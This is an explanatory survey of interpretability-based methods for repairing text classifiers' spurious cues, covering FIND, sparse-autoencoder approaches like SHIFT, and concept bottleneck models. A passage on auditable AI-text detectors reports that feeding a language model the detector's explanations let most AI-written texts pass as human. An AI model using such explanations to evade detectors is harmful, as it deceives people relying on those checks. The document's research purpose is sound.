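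The researchers measured this with differences in error rates. With "nurse" as the positive class, a false positive is a surgeon whom the classifier takes for a nurse. The gap in false positives is

|FPR − FPR_male| + |FPR − FPR_female|

FPR is the false-positive rate for all biographies. The rate for men covers only biographies with words such as *he* and *father*, and the rate for women only those with words such as *she* and *mother*. If the rates are 6% overall, 2% for men and 17% for women, the gap is 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.15. When the overall rate lies between the other two, as it does here, the gap equals the difference between the rates for men and women. The false-negative gap applies the same formula to the rate at which the classifier mistakes nurses for surgeons.

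| Task and repair | Features off | Macro F1 | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.950 | 0.250 | 0.338 |
| Biographies, crowd's choices | 11.3 | 0.934 | 0.163 | 0.149 |
| Biographies, stricter rule | 12 | 0.933 | 0.118 | 0.085 |
| Abusive language, original | 0 | 0.783 | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Abusive language, crowd's choices | 12 | 0.770 | 0.303 | 0.220 |
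| Abusive language, stricter rule | 18 | 0.743 | 0.205 | 0.184 |

For the biographies, the crowd's choices cut the gap in false positives by about a third and the gap in false negatives by more than half. Macro F1 fell by less than two points.

The instructions told workers not to treat gender words as evidence for an occupation, but the majority still kept features with phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", which do fit an occupation. The researchers therefore asked one annotator to review all the word clouds again and switch off every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender word. This removed 12 of 30 features on average (40%, though the paper's text gives 33%). Both gaps shrank further, with almost no further loss of performance. The annotator removed hardly more features than the crowd, so the improvement must have come from the choice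 of features.

### Abusive language

The same procedure failed on a collection of tweets whose abusive class consisted of racist and sexist messages. Classifiers trained on this collection tend to label harmless texts about women as abusive. After the researchers switched off the 12 features that the crowd had voted against, the gap in false positives rose from 0.232 to 0.303. Bias also increased when they tested the modified networks on Wikipedia comments.

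Many of the remaining features mixed abuse with gender. One had phrases such as "these girls are terrible" in its word cloud. A worker who sees that phrase will correctly answer "abusive", and the feature's weights also favor that class, so the feature stays on.

That explains why the bias didn't fall, but not why it grew, a result Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call unexpected. Retraining is a likely reason. Suppose feature A responds to many kinds of insult but has a confusing word cloud, and feature B responds to "girls are terrible" and, more weakly, to "girls are" followed by any other word. If the workers vote to switch A off, the dense layer has to recognise abuse from the remaining features, and retraining may raise B's weight from 1.0 to 1.8. A harmless tweet that gives B a value of 0.5 would then add 0.9 to the abusive class's lead, up from 0.5 before the repair.

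Under the stricter rule, one annotator switched off 18 of the 30 features, including those that detected abuse together with gender. Both gaps fell below their original values, but only by about 0.03, and the researchers don't mark either improvement as statistically significant, although they do mark the improvements for the biographies. The classifier also got worse at detecting abuse. Its macro F1 fell by four points, and its F1 score for the abusive class fell from 0.682 to 0.614.

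On the Wikipedia comments, the stricter rule reduced the gap in false negatives, left the gap in false positives about the same and lowered macro F1 by one point. These results are weaker evidence because the original networks were very poor at detecting abusive comments, with an F1 score of 0.179.

The stricter rule also requires someone to know which bias to look for, whereas part of FIND's appeal is that people might discover problems nobody had suspected. Anyone who already suspects gender bias has other options, such as adding copies of the training texts with the genders swapped.

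If a feature detects several patterns, some useful and some harmful, people can only keep or remove them all. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest combining FIND with training methods that separate different kinds of information in the vector. Another repair seems possible for a network with one convolutional layer. Each filter adds up scores for individual words, so an editor could neutralise the scores of *girls* and *she* and keep the score of *terrible*. However, FIND does not change the extractor, and deeper extractors have no fixed word scores to edit.

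### Texts from another source

The third experiment tested classifiers on a different kind of text from the kind they were trained on. The researchers trained networks on 863 posts about atheism or Christianity from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old internet discussions. They had removed the headers and footers, but many names remained, and the networks used *Keith*, *Gregg* and *Schneider* as evidence for atheism. The test set, called Religion, consisted of web pages on the same two subjects.

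| Trained on | Tested on | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 Newsgroups | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Religion | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Clothing reviews | Mixed product reviews | 0.793 | 0.797 |

Based on the workers' answers, the researchers switched off about 14 features, almost half the network's features. The score on the web pages rose by nearly seven points, and the F1 score for atheism rose by about 15. The score on the original test set fell by 2.5 points. This drop is partly desirable, because those posts come from the same discussions as the training data, so names help the classifier there.

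The clothing reviews had no such obvious cue. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers switched off six features, including one that responded to phrases like "my 3 year old". Parents apparently wrote such phrases in favourable reviews, but the phrases are of little use for judging music. The gains were 0.6 points on music and 0.4 points on mixed products. Both were statistically significant, but few people would collect 900 answers for gains this small. There was little to repair because most of the features were already sensible.

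The researchers did not compare any of the repairs with switching off the same number of features at random, or those with the smallest weights. A classifier that loses half its features might generalise better for reasons unrelated to word clouds. The first experiment makes this less likely, because it compared groups of equal size and the choice of group mattered, but it did not test performance on texts from another source.

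### Correcting single predictions

Most earlier methods had people correct individual predictions. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) surveys 15 studies in which people, or programs standing in for them, responded to explanations and researchers used the responses to fix a language-processing model. Ten of the studies explained only single predictions, and three also explained the whole model. FIND was one of two that explained only the whole model, and the only one that asked people about hidden features. In a talk with the same title, Lertvittayakumjorn (2021) reported that over half of the models researchers had tried to fix were naive Bayes or logistic regression, which are simple enough to read directly.

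The inventors of LIME tried the more common approach in 2016 on a bag-of-words classifier for 20 Newsgroups. Crowd workers saw the words that had most influenced ten predictions and marked the ones that shouldn't matter. The researchers deleted those words from the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process twice. The classifier generalised better after every round. Another method, CAIPI, leaves the training texts intact but adds copies in which the irrelevant words vary while the label stays the same, which discourages the classifier from relying on them.

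Changing the training data works for any model, even one whose features nobody can read. It can also deal with a cue that appears in only a few texts, if someone sees one of them. But people can inspect only a small share of the predictions, and corrections that each make sense can together make the classifier worse, which researchers call a local decision pitfall. FIND was meant to avoid this by basing every word cloud on the whole training set, but this means a rare pattern may never appear in a cloud.

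Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that FIND works better on significant problems, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on less obvious ones, such as the move from one kind of product to another. But in the abusive language experiment the crowd's choices made the bias worse, so the experiments on biographies and newsgroups are better examples of success.

The survey's findings about people support the design of FIND's questions. In the studies it reviews, people's feedback tended to focus on the few features that differed most from what they expected, and lay people were poor at judging how much to change a weight. With FIND, people look at every feature and only have to choose a class for it. The survey also recommends taking feedback from developers or subject experts where possible, mainly because explanations of a bad model can make its users trust it less. The results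 on tweets suggest another reason to do so, since an annotator who knew what the repair was for switched off features that the majority of ten workers had kept.

These studies don't show whether people do better by judging features or single predictions. Researchers had mostly compared a model before and after its repair, or several versions of one method, and differences in interfaces, instructions and pay make user studies hard to repeat. None of the 15 studies measured the total time needed to produce the explanations, collect the feedback and update the model. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also report the criticism that the bugs in such experiments are often too easy. Deleting punctuation and names before training would remove many of them. The criticism applies to the newsgroup result, where a program that recognises names might have done much of the workers' job.

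Some later tools address complaints from the survey. *XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) is open-source software that lets users give feedback on explanations of single predictions or of a whole task. It then updates the model, penalising it when its explanations disagree with the feedback. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had found nobody testing a middle way, in which people respond to explanations for groups of predictions. *Clarify* (2024) comes close to this. Users compare examples that the model got right and wrong, and type a short description of what the errors have in common. The program splits the data by that description and shows an error score, so users can see whether they have found a real weakness before anyone retrains the model. In the example given, the model has trouble with red squares, and it is not yet clear how well people can describe errors on long texts in a few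 words.

### Repairs for transformers

Researchers working on transformers seem to have replaced parts of FIND more often than they repeated its experiments. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues' published code supports only convolutional networks, with LSTMs and transformers listed as future plans. *Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, Lertvittayakumjorn's 2021 doctoral thesis, describes the framework as a way to debug "simple deep text classifiers", which is narrower than the original paper's title.

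*HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), co-written by two of FIND's three inventors, showed people the training examples that had most influenced a BERT model's prediction and used their feedback to reduce the model's reliance on spurious cues. The examples were whole texts that people could read, so unlike FIND, HILDIF did not need to describe any hidden feature to them.

The original paper suggested switching off BERT's attention heads, because its 768 features would take too much work to inspect. Later evidence makes this look plausible. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens used actors' names in film reviews as spurious cues whose effect they could control. They found specific heads that focused on the names and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. But the researchers already knew which cue to look for, while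 the crowd workers had to recognise cues in word clouds.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, do without people altogether. They take the texts of one class and compare a feature's typical size in those that the model got wrong with its typical size in those that it got right:

score = median(wrong) − median(right)

If a feature's medians are 0.9 and 0.3, its score is 0.6. Such a feature is large mainly when the model makes mistakes, so it is probably not good evidence for the class. Zheng and colleagues set every feature with a positive score to zero and retrain the dense layer on equal numbers of examples from each class. The procedure is very close to FIND, except that a formula chooses the features.

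The results are worst-group accuracies, meaning the accuracy on the group of texts that a model handles worst. For CivilComments, a collection of internet comments, a group might be harmless comments that mention a certain religion. For MultiNLI, where the model judges how two sentences relate, the groups depend on whether negation is present. All the models in the table are BERT classifiers.

| Method | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
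|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Dense layer retrained, all features on | 63.4% | 81.5% |
| Dense layer retrained, selected features off | 72.1% | 82.4% |

On CivilComments, the full method gains 25 points, but 24 of them come from retraining with balanced classes, and switching features off adds less than one. Switching features off helps more on MultiNLI, where retraining alone lowers the result. Average accuracy fell on both tasks, by 1.3 and 3.4 points. The choice of texts for computing the scores also matters a great deal. When Zheng and colleagues used the training data instead of held-out texts, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was only 42%, perhaps because the model had memorised patterns in the training texts.

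A test on photographs of faces shows why the mask should contain zeros. Switching the selected features off gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%. Reducing them to a fifth of their value gave 71.5%, no better than the 73.0% from leaving them unchanged. The dense layer can undo the reduction by making the features' weights five times as large, but it cannot restore a feature that is always zero.

In *NeuronTune*, Zheng and colleagues improved their classifiers without describing any features, and they note that the features they switch off may represent other things besides spurious cues. FIND's successful repairs therefore don't prove that anyone understood the features. The workers' ratings in the first experiment are better evidence of understanding, because they predicted which features the network needed.

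*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Using Latent Space Geometry* (2026) removes a direction from each text's vector rather than a single feature. It describes an unwanted influence in an ordinary-language prompt, turns this into a reference point among the model's vectors and removes the corresponding part of each text's vector. In a simplified example with two features, suppose a mention of religion lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), and a comment has the feature vector (2, 1). The comment's strength in that direction is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along the religion direction. Switching off either feature alone would leave some of that component behind and delete other information as well. On CivilComments, the method improved worst-group accuracy by over 20% compared with ordinary training. Much of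 the gain in *NeuronTune* came from retraining with balanced classes, so that figure alone doesn't show how much removing the direction contributes.

People can also look for spurious cues without examining the model's internals. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model proposes cues and writes each one as a small program that returns true or false for a text. Running the programs on the data shows which cues correlate with a class. For each of these cues, the method removes the cue from texts with minimal edits and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Finding a cue such as "contains a person's name" this way would require no word clouds or crowd workers, but a person or language model has to propose the cue first.

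In FIND, people read a list of hidden units and mask the ones that don't belong. A later method called SHIFT applies this approach to transformers, using dictionary features instead of the coordinates of the feature vector.

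## Do sparse autoencoders give transformer classifiers readable features?

Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activations of a trained model. The autoencoder rewrites each activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the longer list has room for a separate entry for each concept the model stores.

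### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns an activation vector x into the long list z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the value of one dictionary feature. The matching column of W_dec is that dictionary feature's direction. The decoder rebuilds x by multiplying each direction by its value and adding up the results, plus a constant vector. Training minimises

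‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second applies the lasso's penalty to activations instead of weights, pushing most activations to zero. Without this penalty, a network with enough units could copy x in a form that is no easier to read. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that one might expect sparse lists to be meaningful because a large collection of texts may cover many concepts, but a single text often contains very few. The autoencoder is trained without labels for these concepts.

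The penalty has the side effect of making feature values too small. Suppose a vector of length 1 points along one dictionary feature's direction, and a is that feature's value. The loss is (1 − a)² + λa, which is lowest at a = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the value is 0.9, so the reconstruction is too small even though the autoencoder has found the right concept. Top-k autoencoders avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values for each input. However, k is the same for every input, whether it involves two concepts or twenty.

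Sparse lists may also not match the concepts a person would choose. In the earlier made-up example with three concepts in two features, a review that praises the food and complains about the price has the vector (0.5, 0.87). Two dictionary features, one for each concept, would each need a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single dictionary feature pointing along (0.5, 0.87) could represent the same review with one value of 1, for a penalty of λ. If reviewers often mention both concepts, training may produce a dictionary feature for "good but expensive".

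### Exploring a news classifier

Kerrigan and colleagues built SAEfarer (September 2026), a tool for showing how dictionary features relate to a text classifier's predictions and errors. Their main example is a BERT model that sorts AG News articles into world, sports, business and science/technology. They train a top-k autoencoder on each token's 768 activations at one layer. The autoencoder has 6,144 dictionary features, of which up to eight can be active per token, so a 50-token article can activate up to 400 different features.

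Some of the features are easy to describe. One responds to sports statistics, another to the Nintendo Wii and DS, and another to hostages. The descriptions fit best when the features activate strongly. One feature's strongest activations are about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones are about international conflict in general. Another responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but also weakly to *shuttled* in an article unrelated to space.

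Nobody can read all 6,144 dictionary features, so SAEfarer ranks them. For each feature, it collects the articles with at least one activating token and builds a confusion matrix of their true and predicted classes. A user who wants to know why the model mistakes technology news for business news can sort the features by the share of their articles that show this error. This ranking can put rare features first. If only four articles activate a feature and the model makes this error on three of them, the feature scores 75%. The table also shows how often each feature is active, so a careful user can spot such cases.

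Five PhD students who work on interpretability tried SAEfarer for 30 minutes each. They generally found the rankings helpful and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100. But some found dictionary features they could not interpret, or whose behaviour they could not reproduce by typing in their own text. One said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". Most also wanted to see all the dictionary features active in a given text, which the tool did not show.

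Kerrigan and colleagues point out that their rankings show correlation, not causation. A dictionary feature for sports statistics will be active mainly in articles the model labels as sports, even if the dense layer ignores that feature.

### From dictionary features to the dense layer

Simple algebra can connect the two if the autoencoder is trained on the feature vector itself. Write f for the feature vector and e for the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so that f = W_dec z + b_dec + e. The scores of the classes are then

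Wf + b = (W W_dec)z + We + (Wb_dec + b)

The matrix W W_dec has one weight per class for every dictionary feature. These weights are calculated directly from the dense layer's weights, without using correlations. In the restaurant example, a class with weights (2, 0) for the two original features has weights of +2, −1 and −1 for food, price and delivery. The table below applies them to the review that praises the food and complains about the price. The autoencoder has no biases and reads each concept at half strength, as in the earlier table of readouts.

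| Dictionary feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the food | 0.5 | +2 | +1.0 |
| Complaint about the price | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Mention of delivery | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Reconstruction error | | | +0.5 |
| **Score** | | | **+1.0** |

The resulting table is like the bag-of-words classifier's, except that half of the score comes from a row without a description. It also still contains the −1 for delivery. The autoencoder lets a reader see this interference from the dense layer but does not remove it.

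For BERT, the algebra holds only for the vector that directly enters the dense layer. If the autoencoder takes the marker's vector from before the extra tanh layer, or from an earlier layer as SHIFT does, there is no such table of fixed weights.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) come closest to this set-up in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. For BERT, they train their autoencoder, ClassifSAE, on the marker's vector just before the classification head. Alongside it, they train a small classifier to reproduce BERT's predictions from only a few of the dictionary features, which concentrates the relevant information in those few. A penalty discourages features from being active in more than 10% of the texts.

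They then replace BERT's vector with a reconstruction from 20 dictionary features and run the rest of the model as usual. The results are averages over four tasks, including AG News and film reviews. HI-Concept is an earlier method that trains its concepts to affect the prediction.

| Method, 20 concepts each | Predictions unchanged | Predictions changed by removing one active concept | Texts in which a concept is active |
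|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k autoencoder | 97.4% | 2.0% | 20.4% |
| ClassifSAE | 97.7% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| HI-Concept | 99.3% | 29.7% | 39.2% |

Twenty numbers are enough to reproduce almost all of BERT's decisions on these tasks, and removing a concept tests its effect directly. HI-Concept's units affect the decision more than ClassifSAE's, but the texts that activate the same unit have less in common. A unit that just meant "sports" would strongly affect the prediction but explain very little. ClassifSAE's example concepts are more specific, such as technology companies and cybersecurity within AG News.

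Le Bail and colleagues label each concept with the class in which its average value is highest, without using the classification head's weights. These labels could be wrong in the same way as SAEfarer's rankings. Dictionary features can make the dense layer readable, up to the reconstruction error, but these two studies mostly describe what correlates with its decisions.

### Removing gender from a biography classifier

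SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming) also leaves the dense layer uninterpreted. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses it to repair a classifier that predicts whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could fit the data equally well using gender or profession. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

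The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed. Its inputs were the activations of the model's second-to-last layer, averaged over the tokens. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs and the residual stream at every layer. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many dictionary features as its input vector had dimensions.

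To find the dictionary features that mattered, they estimated how much setting each one to zero would change the output. They multiplied the feature's value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that value. If the value is 3 and the gradient is 0.2, setting the feature to zero should lower the output by about 0.6. Because the gradient can change between zero and the actual value, they averaged it over ten points in that range.

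This left 67 dictionary features. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each feature most, and at the words that became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, including one that responded to words about women in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. In an optional last step, they retrained the linear layer on the same biased biographies.

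| Method | Agrees with profession | Agrees with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 dictionary features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 ordinary coordinates chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
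| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match the gender label about half the time. The concept bottleneck, a competing method, classifies each biography by its similarity to 20 chosen keywords, such as *hospital* and *tenure*. The methods in the two rows marked "chosen with labels" had an unfair advantage, because the researchers used the balanced data to find the 55 units that contributed most to predicting gender. SHIFT matched the better of these two methods overall and did better for the worst group, which suggests that the human judgements were good.

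Retraining was risky because gender still predicted the profession perfectly in the training data. Retraining helped because the linear layer had little information about gender left to use. FIND could only mask features at the end of the extractor, whereas SHIFT removes signals at many points inside it.

The people who judged the dictionary features had designed the task and knew that gender was the problem, so the experiment doesn't show that someone without this knowledge would have chosen as well. The experiment also compared the features with ordinary coordinates of block and layer outputs. Arora and colleagues later found that the activations of neurons inside the feed-forward blocks are a much better starting point, so SHIFT's advantage over those neurons is uncertain. In the 2024 study, machine-learning researchers, not lay people, rated interpretability. They gave the most influential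 dictionary features for this task an average of 81.5 out of 100, against 36.0 for the coordinates.

SHIFT has since become a way to test autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaces the human judge with an automatic procedure and computes

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

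For the figures above without retraining, this would be (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the biography task with CircuitLasso, which selects dictionary features by fitting a sparse linear classifier. People still pick out the gender-related ones, but the method needs fewer dictionary features and much less computing time than SHIFT.

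### Replacing an opaque detector

One can fit a new layer to the dictionary features instead of explaining an existing dense layer. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, does this for classifiers that decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. The inputs are dictionary features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B, each represented by its highest value in the text. A language model describes each feature, and an automatic test checks how well the description predicts the feature's activity. Only features that pass this test enter a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, so every weight in the final layer has a description.

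The table gives F1 scores. The first column is for texts like the training data, and the others are for texts from different sources.

| Detector | COLING, like training | COLING, second set | COLING, third set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma (opaque) | 98.0 | 86.8 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Over 930 features of style and grammar | 77.9 | 73.1 | 72.0 | 73.5 |
| Dictionary features of the fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8 | 84.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
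| Dictionary features of the original Gemma | 89.4 | 88.6 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| The same, autoencoder adapted to the task's texts | 91.0 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 91.7 |

The readable version of the fine-tuned detector performs nearly as well as the opaque original and much better than the older transparent method. It does less well when few human texts may be wrongly flagged. With a limit of 5%, it catches 64.5% of the AI-written texts in RAID, compared with 74.9% for the opaque detector.

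The best results on the two other COLING sets come from the original Gemma, which was never trained to detect AI text. This is useful for anyone who needs a transparent detector, but it doesn't explain how the fine-tuned detector works. The study also doesn't include a linear classifier on the original Gemma's raw activations, so the better generalisation may come from leaving the model unchanged rather than from the dictionary features.

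Reading the weights exposed some dubious evidence. On academic peer reviews, every trained detector was almost perfect, which made the researchers suspicious. One influential dictionary feature responded to double colons after bold headings, and was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o but only 11 by people. Another responded to the word *thorough*. It is debatable whether such cues are spurious. They are fair evidence if the language model shows the same habit everywhere, but not if they are a quirk of one prompt. Descriptions of the features at least let someone decide case by case.

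To check their interpretation of the weights, the researchers had a language model rewrite texts to remove one described pattern at a time. They then compared the change in the detector's score with the change expected from the dictionary feature. When they used only well-described features, the correlations between the two were 0.80 to 0.81 for peer reviews and 0.41 to 0.62 for the more varied COLING texts. Explanations can also help people evade a detector. When the language model was given the list of active patterns and revised each text three times, 60 to 100% of AI-written texts passed as human.

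*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026), also from October, builds the classes into the autoencoder itself by learning a matrix that records which classes each dictionary feature belongs to. To classify an input without a separate dense layer, it computes roughly the share of active dictionary features that belong to each class and picks the class with the largest share. If 190 of 380 active features belong to "Siamese cat", that class scores about 0.5.

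So far the evidence comes only from pictures. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, three versions of ClasSAE were right 75.0%, 78.9% and 79.9% of the time. An ordinary autoencoder reached 76.0% when the researchers assigned its dictionary features to classes after training. They did not compare ClasSAE with an opaque classifier, so any loss of accuracy from this transparency is unknown. Class labels made the reconstructions worse. The first version explained 93.4% of the variance in the activations, compared with 97.7% when the labels were shuffled. A reader would also have to interpret about 380 active dictionary features per picture, each with a list of classes but no description of what it responds to.

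### Approximations that vary from run to run

A sparse autoencoder's features describe its reconstruction of a vector, but the model computes with the original. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used, the reconstruction errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance. Although this share is small, performance dropped severely when they removed the residual-stream errors from their account of how Pythia chooses verb forms. SHIFT avoids this problem by leaving the errors in place. The classifier keeps working, but it also keeps any information the errors contain, possibly including some about gender.

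How often the decision changes is more relevant for a classifier. ClassifSAE's 20 concepts changed 2.3% of BERT's predictions. An ordinary autoencoder with 20 concepts changed 11% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's predictions.

A second objection concerns the list of dictionary features itself. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired up the dictionary features of two runs so that the pairs were as similar as possible. A pair counted as shared if both its encoder weights and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

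Separate runs on Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,768 dictionary features, and runs on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of about 131,000. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in no other. Many of these were hard to describe, but one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored well in an automatic test.

Retraining a convolutional classifier also changes its features, but it changes the classifier too, whereas retraining an autoencoder changes only the description of the same model. Someone who runs SHIFT with a new autoencoder might have to judge a different list of features, and a spurious cue might have its own dictionary feature in one run but not in the next. Smaller autoencoders shared more features between runs, which is encouraging for SAEfarer with its 6,144 units. However, top-k autoencoders,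 which SAEfarer and ClassifSAE use, were less stable than those with an L1 penalty.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that dictionary features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. That may be enough for repairs, since SHIFT needed features that separated gender from profession, and it does not matter much whether another run would have separated them differently.

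### Comparison with raw activations

If dictionary features are the concepts a model works with, they should make good inputs for new classifiers, especially when data is scarce or noisy. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 two-class tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. For each task, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 dictionary features whose averages differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods, including logistic regression, applied to the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B.

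They tested whether adding dictionary features to the five methods would improve results. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. This procedure selected dictionary features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the five methods alone. Dictionary features also gave no average advantage when examples were few, classes were unequal in size or some labels were wrong. On texts that differed from the training data, they often did worse than logistic regression on raw activations.

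A good description of a feature can still mislead. For example, a dictionary feature for "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

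An earlier, more favourable result from Anthropic used each dictionary feature's highest value in the text, as the AI-text detectors do. This method also helped Kantamneni and colleagues at first, and their dictionary classifiers beat methods that used only the last token on 19.6% of a sample of 60 tasks. The figure fell to 8.7% when they gave the raw activations an equally good way to combine tokens. The AI-text study did not include such a comparison.

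These results, together with similar ones on steering models, led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give such research a lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that the tests all start from a concept someone has already named. An autoencoder loses information in reconstruction, so raw activations are predictably better for detecting a known concept. They think autoencoders are useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for.

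A person checking a text classifier is in both situations, since they know the classes but not the cues. Kantamneni and colleagues discovered such a cue in a collection of human and AI-written texts, where a dictionary feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts usually ended with a full stop, and the human texts more often with a space. Logistic regression on the raw activations could have led to the same finding, because it responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over millions of other tokens. But logistic regression gives only one direction for the whole task. If a classifier relies on five cues, that direction mixes them, while dictionary features give a reader some chance of finding them one by one.

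## Can a classifier be built on features that already have names?

Unlike the methods so far, which try to name the features of a trained model, a concept bottleneck model starts with the names. People or a language model draw up a list of concepts, the classifier scores each text on every concept, and its dense layer receives only these scores. If the design works as intended, the meaning of each input to the dense layer is known from the start. Koh and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for classifying pictures.

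### Scores that a person can correct

Each concept unit is meant to stand for one nameable concept, and its value is the score for that concept. In the usual version, every training text needs a label for its class and one for each concept, and training penalises wrong concept scores as well as wrong classes.

The made-up classifier below has three concept units and receives the review "The soup was lovely, and we only had to wait an hour and a half for it."

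| Concept | Weight | Score | Contribution | Corrected score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the food | +2.0 | 0.9 | +1.8 | 0.9 | +1.8 |
| Complains about the service | −3.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −2.7 |
| Recommends the restaurant | +1.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 | 0.2 | +0.3 |
| Bias | | | −0.5 | | −0.5 |
| **Total** | | | **+1.3** | | **−1.1** |

The model fails to detect the irony and gives the review a 79% probability of being positive. A reader who notices the 0.1 score can change it to 0.9, which lowers the probability to 25%. Here people can correct one score for one text, whereas FIND only let them switch a feature off for all texts.

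However, the model learns nothing from the correction and will probably make the same mistake on the next ironic review. The table also doesn't explain why the model gave a score of 0.1, because the part that produces the scores is as opaque as any other extractor. And the correction helps only if the dense layer uses a score of 0.9 in the way the reader interprets it, which it often doesn't.

### Where the concepts and scores come from

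Few text collections come with concept labels, so most concept bottleneck models for text get their concepts from language models. In Text Bottleneck Models (Ludan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 comes up with the concepts and no person has to label them. C³M combines concepts labelled by people with ones from ChatGPT. Concept Bottleneck LLMs (CB-LLM) take their concepts from ChatGPT, but a text-embedding model does the scoring. It turns the text and the concept's name into vectors, multiplies the matching entries and adds up the products. This takes little compute, but it measures how closely two pieces of text are related, so "nobody threatened me" may score high for "personal threats".

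In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) object that some lists of named features mix topics with ways of speaking, for example "personal threats" with "irony or sarcasm". Their model, which recognises both hate speech and counter-speech, uses only adjectives that social scientists helped choose, such as *derogatory*, *sexist* and *conciliatory*.

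To score a text, the researchers ask Llama 3.1 8B whether a given adjective describes it. They add up the probabilities of all the ways the answer could begin with *yes*, without having the model write one. If *Yes* has a probability of 0.50, *yes* 0.10 and *YES* 0.02, the score is 0.62. Unlike a sampled answer, this score is the same every time, and it distinguishes a confident yes from a less confident one. But each adjective needs its own query, so scoring a text on 100 adjectives takes 100 queries.

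The table gives macro F1 scores on five collections. GermEval contains offensive posts in German, and ELF22 contains open and covert trolling. HS-CS contains hate speech, counter speech and neutral comments. CONAN has seven kinds of reply to hate speech, and TSNH separates counter speech from other comments.

| Classifier | GermEval | ELF22 | HS-CS | CONAN | TSNH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
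| Logistic regression, conventional text representation | 0.586 | 0.556 | 0.413 | 0.322 | 0.693 | 0.514 |
| Logistic regression, adjective scores | 0.777 | 0.671 | 0.577 | 0.602 | 0.723 | 0.670 |
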